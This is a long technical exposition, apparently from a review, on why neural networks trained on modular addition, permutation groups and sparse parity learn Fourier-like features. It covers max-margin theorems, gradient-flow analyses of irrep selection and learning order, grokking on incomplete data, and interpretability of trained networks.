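Training usually minimizes a loss that falls as the margins grow, plus a regularization penalty on the size of the weights. If the penalty is weak, the best solution has large weights, and nearly all of its remaining loss comes from the inputs with the smallest margins. Among networks with the same weight norm, the one with the largest margin then has about the lowest loss. Wei and colleagues proved in 2019 that as the strength of the penalty goes to zero, the margin of the best solution, rescaled to norm 1, approaches γ*. Their result concerns the global minimum of the objective, which gradient descent may not reach. He and colleagues study whether it does by analyzing the training process itself.

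### A network and a distribution that certify each other

Maximizing the margin directly is difficult, because it is a minimum over inputs of a gap that itself contains a maximum over wrong answers. Morwani and colleagues instead look for a pair consisting of a network θ* and a probability distribution q* over the inputs. The pair must meet two conditions:

- q* gives weight only to inputs on which θ* has its smallest margin.
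- No network of norm 1 has a larger average margin under q* than θ* has.

If both hold, θ* has the maximum margin. The smallest margin of any other network is at most its average margin under q*. That average is at most the average for θ*, which equals the smallest margin of θ*.

For every other network with the maximum margin, each "at most" in the argument must also be an equality, so that network too has the best possible average under q*. We can therefore characterize all the solutions by finding one pair and then describing every network that maximizes the average. The symmetries of the complete addition table can take any entry to any other, so the natural guess for q* is the uniform distribution.

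The average score of a network is a sum over its neurons, which suggests evaluating each neuron separately. But the margin also depends on the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is determined by all the neurons together. Morwani and colleagues replace that answer's score with a weighted average of the scores of all the wrong answers, using equal weights for modular addition. This replacement can only overestimate the margin, and it is exact if the wrong answers all tie.

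Under the L_{2,3} norm, any mixture of the best neurons is as good as one of them alone. A neuron of length λ contributes λ³ times as much as the same neuron at length 1, and the norm limits the sum of the cubed lengths to 1. The ordinary L_2 norm would limit the sum of the squared lengths instead. Two neurons, each with half the total squared length, would then together contribute only 2·(1/√2)³ ≈ 0.71 times as much as a single neuron. The best average would come from a network with one neuron, which cannot solve the task, so the certificate would fail.

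### Three factors and one budget

Inside a neuron, the limit does apply to a sum of squares, and the same arithmetic makes it costly to use two frequencies. To see this for addition modulo a prime p, expand the square:

(u(a) + v(b))² w(c) = u(a)² w(c) + v(b)² w(c) + 2 u(a) v(b) w(c)

Adding a constant to w raises the scores of all answers equally, so we can assume that w averages zero. For a fixed a, the correct answer a + b takes every value once as b varies, so the average of u(a)² w(a + b) is zero. The second term vanishes for the same reason, which leaves the product of three weights. Now write u, v and w as sums of waves. The product of a wave in a, a wave in b and a wave in a + b averages to zero over all pairs unless the frequencies match. The average margin of the neuron is therefore

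2/((p − 1)p²) · Σ_{j≠0} û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j)

where the hats denote Fourier coefficients. Each frequency contributes a product of three coefficients, one from each weight vector. The contribution is largest when the phases of u and v add up to the phase of w. The neuron's length limits the sum of the squares of all the coefficients, which acts as a budget.

Suppose the whole budget goes to one frequency, divided equally among u, v and w, and call the product of their coefficients 1. If two frequencies share the budget equally, every coefficient shrinks by a factor of 1/√2 and each product by (1/√2)³ ≈ 0.354, so the two products sum to about 0.71. A 90:10 division gives 0.89, and an equal division among all 35 frequencies of a 71-hour clock gives 0.17. With only two factors in each product, two frequencies would give 2·(1/√2)² = 1, so concentrating the budget on one frequency would bring no advantage.

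The best neurons are therefore pure waves. Up to a common scale, their weights are

u(a) = cos(θ_u + 2πζa/p), v(b) = cos(θ_v + 2πζb/p), w(c) = cos(θ_w + 2πζc/p)

with a single frequency ζ and phases that satisfy θ_u + θ_v = θ_w.

To complete the certificate, Morwani and colleagues need to build a network from these neurons in which all inputs have the same margin and all wrong answers tie. They expand cos(2πζ(a + b − c)/p) into four products of three sines or cosines. Two squaring units can compute each product, because (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy. Each frequency therefore needs eight neurons, and all (p − 1)/2 frequencies together need 4(p − 1), the width the theorem requires. The sum of the cosines over all frequencies is (p − 1)/2 for the right answer and −1/2 for every wrong one, so the wrong answers tie. The maximum margin is √(2/27)/(√p (p − 1)), or about 0.00046 for p = 71.

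The ties also explain why every frequency must appear. In any network with the maximum margin, the averaged score of the wrong answers must equal the highest wrong score, so all the wrong answers must tie. Apart from a term that is the same for all answers, the scores are then zero everywhere except at the correct answer. A vector with a single nonzero entry has equal power at every frequency, and each neuron supplies only one frequency, so the network needs neurons for all of them.

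For p = 71, the non-Fourier solution mentioned earlier reaches only about a sixth of the maximum margin. It is a lookup table with two neurons for each pair (a, b). The neurons' weights are one-hot apart from sign and scale, and the outputs of each pair of neurons cancel unless the input is exactly (a, b). With its weights scaled as well as possible, this network has a margin of 2/(3√3 p²), which is 0.000076 for p = 71.

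### The general theorem, worked for S_3

Morwani and colleagues prove a similar theorem for finite groups whose irreps all have real matrices. These groups include S_3 and the other groups of all permutations of a set. The condition excludes cyclic groups with more than two elements, which need the separate theorem for prime p. Neither theorem covers the group of 12 rotations of a tetrahedron, for example, because some of its irreps are complex.

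For an irrep of dimension d, the Fourier coefficients of u, v and w are d×d matrices α, β and γ, and the trace of αβγᵀ replaces the product of three numbers. Dividing a neuron's budget between irreps lowers its value as before, but the irreps no longer compete on equal terms. The best value that a neuron can reach with one irrep is proportional to

(1/√d) · (1 − Σ_c τ_c χ(c)/d)

where χ is the character and c runs over all group elements except the identity. The number τ_c is the weight on the wrong answer that differs from the right one by c.

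Equal weights, which worked for modular addition, fail for S_3. With a weight of 1/5 on each wrong answer, the sign irrep has a value of 1.2 and the two-dimensional irrep only 1.2/√2 ≈ 0.85. All the best neurons would then use the sign irrep, which only distinguishes rotations from reflections, so no network of such neurons can solve the task. Morwani and colleagues therefore choose weights that give the irreps equal value. For S_3, the weights are 0.275 on each wrong answer that differs from the right one by a rotation and 0.150 on each that differs by a reflection, which gives both irreps a value of 0.90.

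The weights have to be positive, and this is the source of the theorem's main condition. It concerns conjugacy classes, which are sets of group elements that differ only by relabeling. S_3 has three of them: the identity, the rotations and the reflections. For every class C except the identity, the sum of d^{1.5} χ(C) over the nontrivial irreps must be negative:

| Class | Sign irrep (d = 1) | Two-dimensional irrep (d = 2) | Sum |
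|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2.83 × (−1) = −2.83 | −1.83 |
| Reflections | 1 × (−1) = −1 | 2.83 × 0 = 0 | −1 |

S_3 meets the condition. The theorem also requires at least 2Σd³ neurons, which comes to 2(1 + 8) = 18. The maximum margin is

γ* = 2/(3√(3|G|) · Σd^{2.5}) = 2/(12.73 × 6.66) ≈ 0.0236

In any network that reaches this margin, each neuron uses a single nontrivial irrep for its input and output weights, and both nontrivial irreps appear. The lookup table has a margin of 0.0107 on S_3, a little under half the maximum, so irreps have a much smaller advantage than they do for addition modulo 71.

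A maximum margin determines a neuron's irrep, but not how to interpret the neuron. In the best neurons, the coefficient matrices have rank one, so no neuron contains the full 2×2 matrix of a group element. In the construction that Morwani and colleagues use, each neuron uses single matrix entries, and 16 neurons together compute the trace of R(a)R(b)R(c)⁻¹, where R(g) is the 2×2 matrix of the element g. If the first coordinate axis points at corner 1 of the triangle, the top-left entry of R(g) is 1 when g leaves corner 1 in place and −1/2 otherwise. A neuron with these weights distinguishes only whether an element leaves corner 1 in place, so the margin theorem is compatible with both Stander and colleagues' account of the trained networks and one based on matrix multiplication.

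### Groups that fail the condition

The character condition holds for the groups of all permutations of up to five objects, but only narrowly for S_5, where the sum is −0.30 for permutations that cycle all five objects. For groups that fail the condition, Morwani and colleagues restrict the certificate to a subset of the irreps and an equal number of conjugacy classes. They solve one set of linear equations for the weights on wrong answers and another for the strengths of the irreps. The certificate is valid if all the solutions are nonnegative, no excluded irrep has a higher value than the included ones, and no excluded class of wrong answers gets a higher score than the included classes.

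The network then contains only irreps from the subset, still one per neuron. Some wrong answers score lower than they need to, and adding the missing irreps would not increase the margin. The paper does not prove that every group has a suitable subset, so this part only gives a procedure for checking a given group.

### Sparse parity

The same method works for sparse parity, a task outside modular arithmetic. The input is n bits, each 1 or −1, and the target is the product of k of them. Bit flips generate a commutative group with 2ⁿ elements, whose harmonics are the products of subsets of the bits. The target is therefore one of these harmonics.

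The network receives the bits as n numbers instead of as a one-hot vector over the group. Each neuron raises a weighted sum of the bits to the kth power and multiplies the result by two output weights, one for each answer. Morwani and colleagues show that its average margin is

√2 · k! · β · (the product of its weights on the k relevant bits)

where β measures how strongly the neuron's output separates the two answers. This is again a product under a budget of squares, with k + 1 factors. Since all the factors belong to the same product, the best division of the budget is an equal one. Each relevant bit has a weight of magnitude 1/√(k + 1), β has the same magnitude, and the irrelevant bits have weight zero. For k = 4, spending 20% of the budget on irrelevant bits would reduce the value by 43%.

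These weights are not harmonic features, because each bit changes sign under a different set of flips and so belongs to a different irrep of the group. The weights (1, −1, 1, 1, 0, ..., 0) therefore have a power share of only 1/4. The output of such a neuron contains products of two bits as well as the product of all four, and the unwanted terms cancel only when eight neurons with different sign patterns are summed. In this task, the predicted harmonic appears in the network's output, while the weights reflect another symmetry, in which exchanging two relevant bits leaves the answer unchanged.

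### Trained networks and the predicted margin

Morwani and colleagues trained networks on all of these tasks, always with more neurons than the theorems require:

| Task | Neurons required | Neurons used | Maximum margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 71 | 280 | 500 | 0.00046 |
| Parity of 4 bits out of 10 | 8 | 40 | 0.61 |
| S_3 | 18 | 30 | 0.0236 |
| S_4 | 126 | 200 | 0.0021 |
| S_5 | 1,190 | 2,000 | 0.00013 |

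The margins approached the theoretical maximum in every task. For addition, the power shares were near 1 with squaring units and near 0.9 with ReLU units, as described above. In both networks, the neurons were spread almost evenly over the 35 frequencies. In the parity network, the neurons with the largest weights had equal magnitudes on the four relevant bits, as predicted.

In the networks trained on S_3, S_4 and S_5, each neuron's power was spread over the irreps at the start of training and concentrated on one irrep by the end. The larger irreps also took up more neurons, as in the proof's construction, which uses 2d³ neurons for an irrep of dimension d. For S_5, this gives two neurons for the sign irrep and 432 for the six-dimensional one.

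These runs show that gradient descent can come close to the maximum margin, but the researchers chose conditions that made this likely. They penalized the norm that appears in the theorem and repeatedly doubled the learning rate, from 0.05 to 51.2 for addition and to 1,638 for S_3, because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the loss falls. The ReLU network with an ordinary L_2 penalty, which is closest to normal practice, is the one whose neurons were not quite pure waves.

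### Other activations and more inputs

For ReLU units, the L_2 norm is the one that lets neurons be combined freely, since doubling all the weights multiplies the output by 2² and not 2³. The prediction therefore fails because changing the activation alters the shape of the best neuron, not because of the norm.

The clearest evidence comes from the networks in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026), which had 256 ReLU neurons and were trained with weight decay on addition modulo 97. The input weights of most neurons were close to square waves, with intermediate values only where the sign changed. A square wave has a power share of about 0.81, so the 0.9 that Morwani and colleagues measured would fit a partly flattened cosine. Two other predictions of the theorem still held with ReLU. In every neuron with a clear period, u, v and w had the same dominant frequency,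 and the phases of u and v summed almost exactly to the phase of w.

A calculation by Swaroop suggests that the margin itself favors the flattened shape. With cosine output weights, a ReLU neuron adds on average 0.135 to the score of the correct answer if its input weights are cosines, and 0.203 if they are square waves of the same height. The square-wave weight vectors are √2 times as long, but dividing 0.203 by this factor still gives 0.143, about 6% more than the cosine. So pure cosines do not maximize the average margin of a ReLU neuron, and the theorem's exact waveform seems to be specific to squaring units.

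*Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) constructs a network of 2p sine units with a high margin, but does not show that the margin is the highest possible. The first-layer weights are angles that rise steadily and then jump back by a full turn, so they form sawtooth waves with a power share of about 0.61. But the neurons' outputs are exact sines and cosines of the sum.

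Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the theorem for addition to sums of k numbers. They use units that compute the kth power and the L_{2,k+1} norm, which makes the average margin a sum of products of k + 1 coefficients. Mixing frequencies therefore reduces the margin more as k grows. For k = 4, dividing the budget equally between two frequencies gives only 2·(1/√2)⁵ ≈ 0.35 of the margin from a single frequency. The required width is 2^{2k−2}(p − 1), which quadruples with each additional number. Li and colleagues trained a network of exactly this width, 2,944 neurons, to add four numbers modulo 47. After training, each neuron had almost all its power at one frequency, and the neurons were spread nearly evenly over all 23 frequencies.

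### Missing data and too few neurons

These theorems all assume the complete data set. If some pairs are missing, waves of different frequencies no longer average out exactly, and the uniform distribution over the training pairs loses the symmetry that made it a good guess.

Missing pairs also make memorization more competitive. The lookup table's margin is inversely proportional to the number of pairs it stores, while the Fourier network has the same margin on every pair. For squaring units and p = 71, the lookup table has a little over half the margin of the Fourier network when 30% of the pairs are available, and it overtakes the Fourier network below about 17%. This comparison covers only two networks, so it does not identify the best solution for incomplete data, but it suggests that the preference for waves should persist when many pairs are missing, though not when nearly all are.

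The experiments are consistent with this. The pattern appeared when Li and colleagues trained on half of the 47⁴ possible inputs and when Swaroop trained on 30% of the pairs. It also appeared when Swaroop replaced 30% of the training labels with random wrong ones. Those networks got only 0.40% of the unseen pairs right, but replacing their weights with ideal waves of the same frequencies and phases raised this to 95.8%, so they had learned usable harmonics.

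The width requirement also matters. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, considered a single ReLU neuron trained on the complete addition table without regularization. One neuron cannot get every pair right, so there is no positive margin to maximize, and the outcome depends on the course of training. Memana proved that, for every prime p of at least 5, a neuron with random starting weights has a positive probability of ceasing to respond to any input before it settles on a frequency. An appendix, first drafted by the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, adds starting points from which the neuron stays active but memorizes a single entry of the addition table, so that its power spreads equally over all the frequencies, as in the lookup table.

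## Does gradient descent find these features, and in what order?

The margin theorems describe the best possible network, but training can end at a worse one, as happens with Memana's single ReLU neuron. Two 2026 papers therefore analyze training. He and colleagues study how each neuron settles on one irrep, and Marchetti and colleagues, in *Sequential Group Composition*, study the order in which a network learns the irreps. Both papers replace the small steps of gradient descent with gradient flow, in which the weights move continuously down the slope of the loss.

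### An energy for each neuron

Like Morwani and colleagues, He and colleagues study a squaring network trained on every pair of group elements, but they give each neuron a separate scale s. Each neuron adds s(u(a) + v(b))² w(c) to the score of answer c. In the first stage of training, the vectors u, v and w change direction but keep length 1, and the scale s stays fixed at the same small value for all neurons.

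The loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. When s is small, all scores are close to zero and all answers are about equally probable. Apart from a constant, the loss is then approximately the average score of all answers minus the score of the right one. This approximate loss is a sum with one term per neuron, so each neuron moves as if the others did not exist. Moving down the loss means moving up the neuron's energy:

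Ω = Σ_ρ d_ρ tr(ŵ[ρ]† v̂[ρ] û[ρ])

The sum runs over the nontrivial irreps, and d_ρ is the dimension of ρ. Up to a constant factor, Ω is the neuron's average margin with equal weights on all wrong answers. Morwani and colleagues maximize this margin, which is a product of three factors.

The same product determines how the weights move. At each frequency of a commutative group, the coefficient of one weight vector grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two. If all three have magnitude α and their phases match, α grows at a rate proportional to α², so a frequency that starts slightly ahead increases its percentage lead. For example, if two frequencies start with magnitudes of 1.1 and 1, the stronger one reaches 110 by the time the weaker one reaches 10, and a 10% lead has become a ratio of 11 to 1. Holding the vectors at length 1 does not change this ratio, because it shrinks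 both magnitudes by the same factor. With only two factors in the energy, α would grow at a rate proportional to α, and the lead would stay at 10%.

He and colleagues prove that the strongest frequency at the start wins this competition, and that its advantage over the others grows exponentially. This result assumes that the phases already match and that the input and output weights start with equal magnitudes at every frequency. They also show that the phases of a single-frequency neuron come to match exponentially fast. From a general starting point, both processes happen at once, and the main theorem guarantees that a single frequency wins but does not identify which one.

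### Why mixtures do not last

The main theorem covers every finite group, including those that the margin theorems leave out. It states that under the approximate loss, with probability 1 over the random starting weights, each neuron converges to a state with three properties:

- Only one nontrivial irrep and its conjugate remain in u, v and w.
- The three coefficient matrices for that irrep have rank one.
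- Each matrix is a positive multiple of a product of the other two: ŵ of v̂û, û of v̂†ŵ, and v̂ of ŵû†.

In a commutative group, the last property means that the phases of u and v add up to the phase of w, as in the margin theorem.

The proof lists all the points where the flow can come to rest and rules out the unwanted ones. For example, a neuron divided equally between two frequencies stays that way because both grow at the same rate. But any small difference between them grows, so this point is a saddle, from which the energy rises in at least one direction. The starting points that lead to such a saddle have zero volume, so a random start has probability zero of being one of them. Coefficient matrices of higher rank are unstable for the same reason. The two singular values of a 2×2 matrix act like two frequencies, and only one survives.

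Resting points with negative energy require a different argument. The differences between the squared magnitudes of û, v̂ and ŵ are all multiplied by the same factor over time, and this factor grows without limit if the energy stays negative. The differences themselves can't grow without limit, because the weight vectors have fixed length. The energy can therefore stay negative only if the differences are all exactly zero at the start, which also has probability zero.

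The theorem takes time to infinity, but He and colleagues control the error of the approximate loss only over finite times. If M is the number of neurons and K a constant, the squared distance between a weight vector under the true loss and the same vector under the approximate loss is at most

s(exp(K s √|G| t / M) − 1)

after time t. This bound grows exponentially, but the gap in the argument is smaller than it looks. The approximate flow moves at a speed proportional to s, so the time it needs to bring a neuron within some chosen distance of a single irrep is proportional to 1/s. At that time the exponent no longer depends on s, and the factor s in front can make the whole bound as small as desired. With a small enough scale, the neuron therefore also comes close to a single irrep under the true loss. The bound does not show that it stays there.

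The second stage of training freezes the directions and changes only the scale. If the network already gives the right answer the highest score for every pair, a scale shared by all neurons grows at least logarithmically and the loss falls to zero. Ordinary training is not divided into stages this way.

### How the neurons produce the answer

A neuron with a single irrep cannot solve the task alone, so the network's accuracy depends on which irreps and phases its neurons have. He et al. work this out for commutative groups with an odd number of elements, assuming that both inputs share weights (u = v). As the number of neurons goes to infinity, all nontrivial irreps become equally common and the phases spread evenly around the circle.

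For addition modulo n, a neuron with frequency ω and phase φ contributes

(cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ))² cos(ωc + 2φ)

to the score of answer c, up to scale. Expanding the square and averaging over all phases leaves

½ cos(ω(a + b − c)) + ¼ cos(ω(2a − c)) + ¼ cos(ω(2b − c))

These cosines cancel when summed over all frequencies, except where one of their arguments is zero. The scores therefore peak at the right answer, a + b, with two "ghost" peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5 modulo 15, the main peak is at 8 and the ghosts are at 6 and 10. In a general commutative group, the ghosts are at the squares of the inputs. The right answer always has the highest score, so the infinitely wide network has perfect accuracy.

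The proof excludes groups with an even number of elements, and for a network with shared weights the same calculation shows why. If a = 1 and b = 5 modulo 8, the ghost peaks at 2a and 2b both fall at 2, and together they are as high as the peak at the correct answer, 6. The ghost peaks occur because the weights are shared, so if u and v are separate and have independent phases, averaging removes the terms in 2a and 2b and leaves only the peak at a + b.

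### Experiments with two inputs

He et al. trained 1,024 neurons on all 225 pairs from C_3×C_5, which has the same structure as addition modulo 15. Each neuron ended up with one frequency and its conjugate, and its output phase matched the sum of its input phases. The neurons were spread almost evenly over the seven conjugate pairs of frequencies, with about 146 per pair. The phases of u and v were evenly distributed and independent of each other.

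A non-commutative test used a group of 21 elements, the maps x → mx + r on the numbers modulo 7, where m is 1, 2 or 4. The group has three irreps of dimension 1 and two of dimension 3 that are complex conjugates of each other. The margin theorems do not cover this case. The network reached perfect accuracy, although the accuracy proof covers only commutative groups. In the 20 neurons with the strongest weights, the Fourier coefficients were close to zero outside one irrep and its conjugate. The ratio of the second singular value to the first fell towards zero during training, as the rank-one prediction requires, and the matrices aligned across layers.

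The experiments also show that the energy does not determine how many neurons each irrep gets. The highest energy that a neuron can reach with an irrep falls as the irrep's dimension rises. But a random weight vector starts with more of its squared length in larger irreps, because an irrep of dimension d occupies d² of the |G| dimensions. For S_4, the permutations of four objects, the two effects pull in opposite directions:

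| Irrep of S_4 | Highest energy (sign irrep = 1) | Average share of a random weight vector |
|---|---|---|
| Sign (d = 1) | 1 | 4% |
| Two-dimensional | 0.71 | 17% |
| Each three-dimensional | 0.58 | 38% |

In the trained networks, larger irreps had more neurons, so the head start outweighed the difference in energy. He and colleagues show this preference experimentally and offer the head start as an explanation, but they don't prove how often each irrep wins.

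### One irrep at a time

With a fixed, tiny scale, no neuron influences another. In ordinary training, some neurons grow first and reduce the error, which changes what the remaining neurons learn. Marchetti and colleagues analyze this process with Alternating Gradient Flows, a framework that Kunin and colleagues introduced in 2025 for two-layer networks whose weights start extremely close to zero.

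A neuron near zero is dormant. Its output is a product of several small weights, so it barely affects the network and grows very slowly. The framework treats training as a repetition of two steps:

1. Each dormant neuron turns towards the direction of greatest utility, which is the average inner product between its output and the network's remaining error. The neurons with the highest utility become active first.
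2. The active neurons grow quickly and adjust together until they have reduced the loss as far as they can. The remaining error changes, and the dormant neurons turn towards what is still missing.

The loss curve should therefore look like a staircase, with a plateau during each search and a sharp drop when new neurons become active.

The network receives k encoded group elements and must output the encoding of their product. Training minimizes the squared error. The encoding uses a chosen vector x, which has one number per group element and need not be one-hot. Each element g is represented by x with its entries rearranged by g. The hidden units compute a polynomial of degree k.

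Marchetti and colleagues prove that utility is highest when a neuron's weights lie entirely in one irrep and its conjugate. The next irrep is the one, among those not yet learned, with the largest value of

‖x̂[ρ]‖^(k+1) / (C_ρ d_ρ)^((k−1)/2)

Here ‖x̂[ρ]‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix x̂[ρ] stretches any vector, and C_ρ is 1 for a real irrep and 2 for one that differs from its conjugate. The encoding enters the utility once for each input and once for the answer, so the exponent is k + 1. The denominator arises because a weight vector of fixed length has smaller Fourier coefficients in an irrep with more dimensions.

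### The order for S_3

For S_3 with one-hot inputs, x is 1 at the identity and 0 elsewhere. Every x̂[ρ] is then an identity matrix, with a stretching factor of 1, and only the denominator matters. (The theorem also requires subtracting the average from x, which removes only the trivial irrep.) The sign irrep has a score of 1 for any number of inputs, while the score of the two-dimensional irrep is 2^(−(k−1)/2):

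| Number of inputs | Sign irrep | Two-dimensional irrep |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.25 |

The network should learn the sign irrep first, and the difference should be clearer with more inputs.

The network learns the sign irrep first, although learning the two-dimensional irrep first would reduce the loss faster. Learning an irrep reduces the loss in proportion to the irrep's share of the squared length of x. After centering, the sign irrep contributes 1/6 to this squared length and the two-dimensional irrep contributes 4/6. Learning the sign irrep therefore removes only a fifth of the loss, and learning the two-dimensional irrep removes the rest. A single neuron can capture only part of a larger irrep, so its utility is low even though the whole irrep accounts for more of the loss.

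A different encoding can reverse the order. For two inputs, making the two-dimensional component of x about 13% stronger than in the one-hot encoding is enough, since 1.13³/√2 is slightly more than 1. For five inputs, the component must be at least 26% stronger.

Marchetti and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks on S_3 with two to five one-hot inputs. The sign irrep appeared first, and the delay before the two-dimensional irrep appeared grew with the number of inputs. The order is good evidence for the formula, but the growing delay is weaker evidence because they also varied two settings that affect how long a plateau lasts. They changed the size of the starting weights from 0.0000002 for two inputs to 0.002 for five, and used a lower learning rate for two inputs than for the rest.

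The result does not contradict He and colleagues' finding that larger irreps get more neurons. A few neurons with the sign irrep can grow first because their utility is higher, even if most neurons are turning towards the two-dimensional irrep. There is still some tension between the theories, because the formula assumes that the neurons that become active have reached the highest utility available, whereas in He and colleagues' analysis a neuron that has converged to a less favorable irrep stays there. The predicted order should therefore be more reliable in wide networks, where some neurons are likely to start out close to the best irrep.

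### Staircases and their assumptions

The clearest staircases come from two-input tasks on commutative and non-commutative groups. Networks of squaring units learned the irreps one at a time in the predicted order, with a plateau in the loss before each drop. To make the steps visible, Marchetti and colleagues designed encodings that gave the irreps widely separated strengths, made the low-dimensional ones strongest and avoided components too weak to be learned. When two irreps had similar strengths, the network tended to learn them together. The experiments confirm the formula where it predicts a clear order, but they do not show that training usually proceeds in steps. The theorem also does not cover ties, such as those that one-hot inputs produce on a cyclic group of odd size.

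The theory also assumes that enough neurons for an irrep become active simultaneously and then stay with it while they reduce the loss. Marchetti and colleagues checked the second part by measuring how much of each neuron's power lay in its strongest irrep throughout training. With smaller starting weights, the neurons concentrated on one irrep more quickly and mostly stayed there, so that part seems to hold approximately in the regime the theory describes.

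They also have a partial proof. For two inputs, the part of the loss that depends on the product of the inputs' contributions never pushes a neuron towards a different irrep, but the squared terms can do so until several neurons together cancel them.

Other activation functions gave mixed results on cyclic groups. ReLU networks learned the frequencies in steps, in a similar order to networks with polynomial activations, and so did two-input networks with GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. In two-input tanh networks, several frequencies seemed to emerge at roughly the same time. Near zero, tanh has no squared term, which is the term that multiplies two inputs, so a tanh network has to combine them another way.

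### When some of the data are missing

Both 2026 theorems assume training on all possible inputs, so they cannot explain how a network gets unseen pairs right. Tian (2025) analyzed training on incomplete data in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*. In this account, the output layer first memorizes the training pairs using the hidden layer's random features. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, keeps this fit slightly imperfect, and the small remaining error then trains the hidden layer. In an experiment on addition modulo 71, a network with 2,048 neurons trained on 40% of the pairs generalized with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not with zero.

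While the hidden layer is still nearly random, its neurons learn independently, each by gradient ascent on its own energy function. To compute this energy, one subtracts the neuron's average activation from each of its activations, adds up the results separately for each correct answer, squares these sums and takes half their total. For squaring units and complete data, Tian proves that every local maximum lies in a single irrep or a conjugate pair. The energy at the maximum is |G|/(8d) for a real irrep and |G|/(16d) for a conjugate pair, which ranks the irreps in the same order as Marchetti and colleagues' formula for two one-hot inputs. Tian also proves that once the network has learned some of the irreps, only those it has not learned remain as local maxima. This agrees with the second step of Alternating Gradient Flows.

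When a network trains on a random subset of the pairs in the group's table, the maxima for irreps of dimension d remain with high probability if the subset has at least of order d²|G| log |G| pairs. The complete table has |G|² pairs, so for cyclic groups the required fraction shrinks roughly as log |G| / |G|. It should be about 3.6 times smaller for addition modulo 127 than modulo 23. Tian trained networks on cyclic groups of prime and composite size and on products of cyclic groups, and the boundary between generalizing and memorizing followed this curve closely.

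The theorem is less informative for large irreps. For the six-dimensional irrep of S_5, d²|G| log |G| is about 20,700, more than the 14,400 pairs in the complete table. The theorem leaves a constant factor unspecified, so it may guarantee nothing in this case.

With too little data, a memorizing solution can have higher energy than a generalizing one. In the extreme case where all training pairs have the same answer, Tian proves that the highest-energy squaring neuron responds to a single pair. In less extreme cases, both kinds of maximum can exist, and the learning rate can determine which one training reaches. On addition modulo 127 with 20% of the pairs, networks trained at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 learned waves and generalized. At 0.005, training ended at a memorizing solution with much higher energy. The smaller steps apparently kept the weights near the lower, wave-like maximum,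 so gradient descent found harmonic features in this case because it did not reach the higher-energy memorizing solution.

### Similar features without a neural network

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, obtained related features with kernel machines, which make predictions from a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. A kernel machine has no hidden layer and normally does not learn features. The researchers added feature learning by repeating three steps:

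1. Fit the kernel machine exactly to the training data by solving a system of linear equations.
2. Measure how strongly its outputs respond to small changes in the inputs, and record the average response in a matrix with one row and one column per input coordinate.
3. Use the square root of this matrix to transform the inputs, so that directions with a strong effect count for more in the next fit.

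They applied this procedure to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61, with a random subset of the pairs as training data. The model fit the training data exactly in every round, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then rose sharply to 100%. The procedure therefore reproduces the sudden improvement seen in grokking without using gradient descent to fit the model.

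The feature matrix changed gradually, even while accuracy did not. For addition and subtraction, the block that links the two inputs approached a circulant matrix or a mirrored version, constant along its antidiagonals. For multiplication and division, the same pattern appeared after the researchers reordered the numbers by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The Fourier transform reduces such a block to separate frequencies, as in the eigenvector argument. Mallinar and colleagues also found block-circulant patterns in the weights of neural networks trained on modular arithmetic.

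These results support the idea that task symmetry, rather than a peculiarity of neural networks, leads to harmonics. But they provide little evidence about concentration on one irrep. A circulant matrix can contain every frequency at any strength, and ordinary kernel machines learned the tasks easily from inputs transformed with random circulant matrices. The kernel method has no neurons that could each specialize in a frequency, so it has no counterpart to the competition in which one irrep eliminates the others.

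## Do networks trained on non-commutative groups use the predicted irreps?

Most theorems on group composition cover squaring units trained on every pair of group elements, not ReLU networks trained on only some of the pairs. Several researchers have analyzed such ReLU networks neuron by neuron. They agree that almost every neuron uses a single irrep, as the theory predicts for squaring units, but disagree about how the neurons together compute the answer.

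### An algorithm that multiplies matrices

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on two cyclic groups (C_113 and C_118) and five non-commutative ones. D_59 and D_61 are the symmetry groups of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides. S_5 and S_6 contain all permutations of five and six objects, and A_5 contains the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. For each group, they trained four one-layer transformers and four simpler networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units.

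They proposed that all these networks use the same algorithm, which generalizes the trigonometric method for modular addition. For inputs a and b and an irrep ρ, it has three steps:

1. The input weights convert a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The hidden layer multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. The output weights score each candidate answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹, which is the character χ(abc⁻¹).

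A character is largest at the identity, so no wrong answer scores higher than the correct one, although some wrong answers tie with it if the sign irrep is used alone. With the two-dimensional irrep of S_3, for example, the correct answer scores 2, the two answers that differ from it by a rotation score −1, and the three that differ by a reflection score 0. For a cyclic group, the scores reduce to cos(w(a + b − c)).

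The most detailed evidence comes from a network with 128 hidden neurons, trained on 40% of the 14,400 pairs from S_5. It used only two of the six nontrivial irreps, the sign irrep and the four-dimensional "standard" irrep. The standard irrep, the counterpart of the triangle's plane for S_3, consists of the matrices that permute the five corners of a regular simplex in four dimensions. Together, the two irreps occupy 17 of the 120 dimensions available to a weight vector, so random weights would have about 14% of their squared length there. The trained network's input weights had almost 100% there, and its output weights had 94%. Of the 128 neurons, 119 used the standard irrep, 7 used the sign irrep, and 2 never responded.

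Chughtai and colleagues also tested whether the network depends on the product matrix. Deleting the part of the hidden activity that matches ρ(ab) for the standard irrep raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 from giving all 120 answers equal probability. Deleting the corresponding part for the sign irrep raised the loss to 0.0009, and deleting the parts that depend on a or b alone did not change it.

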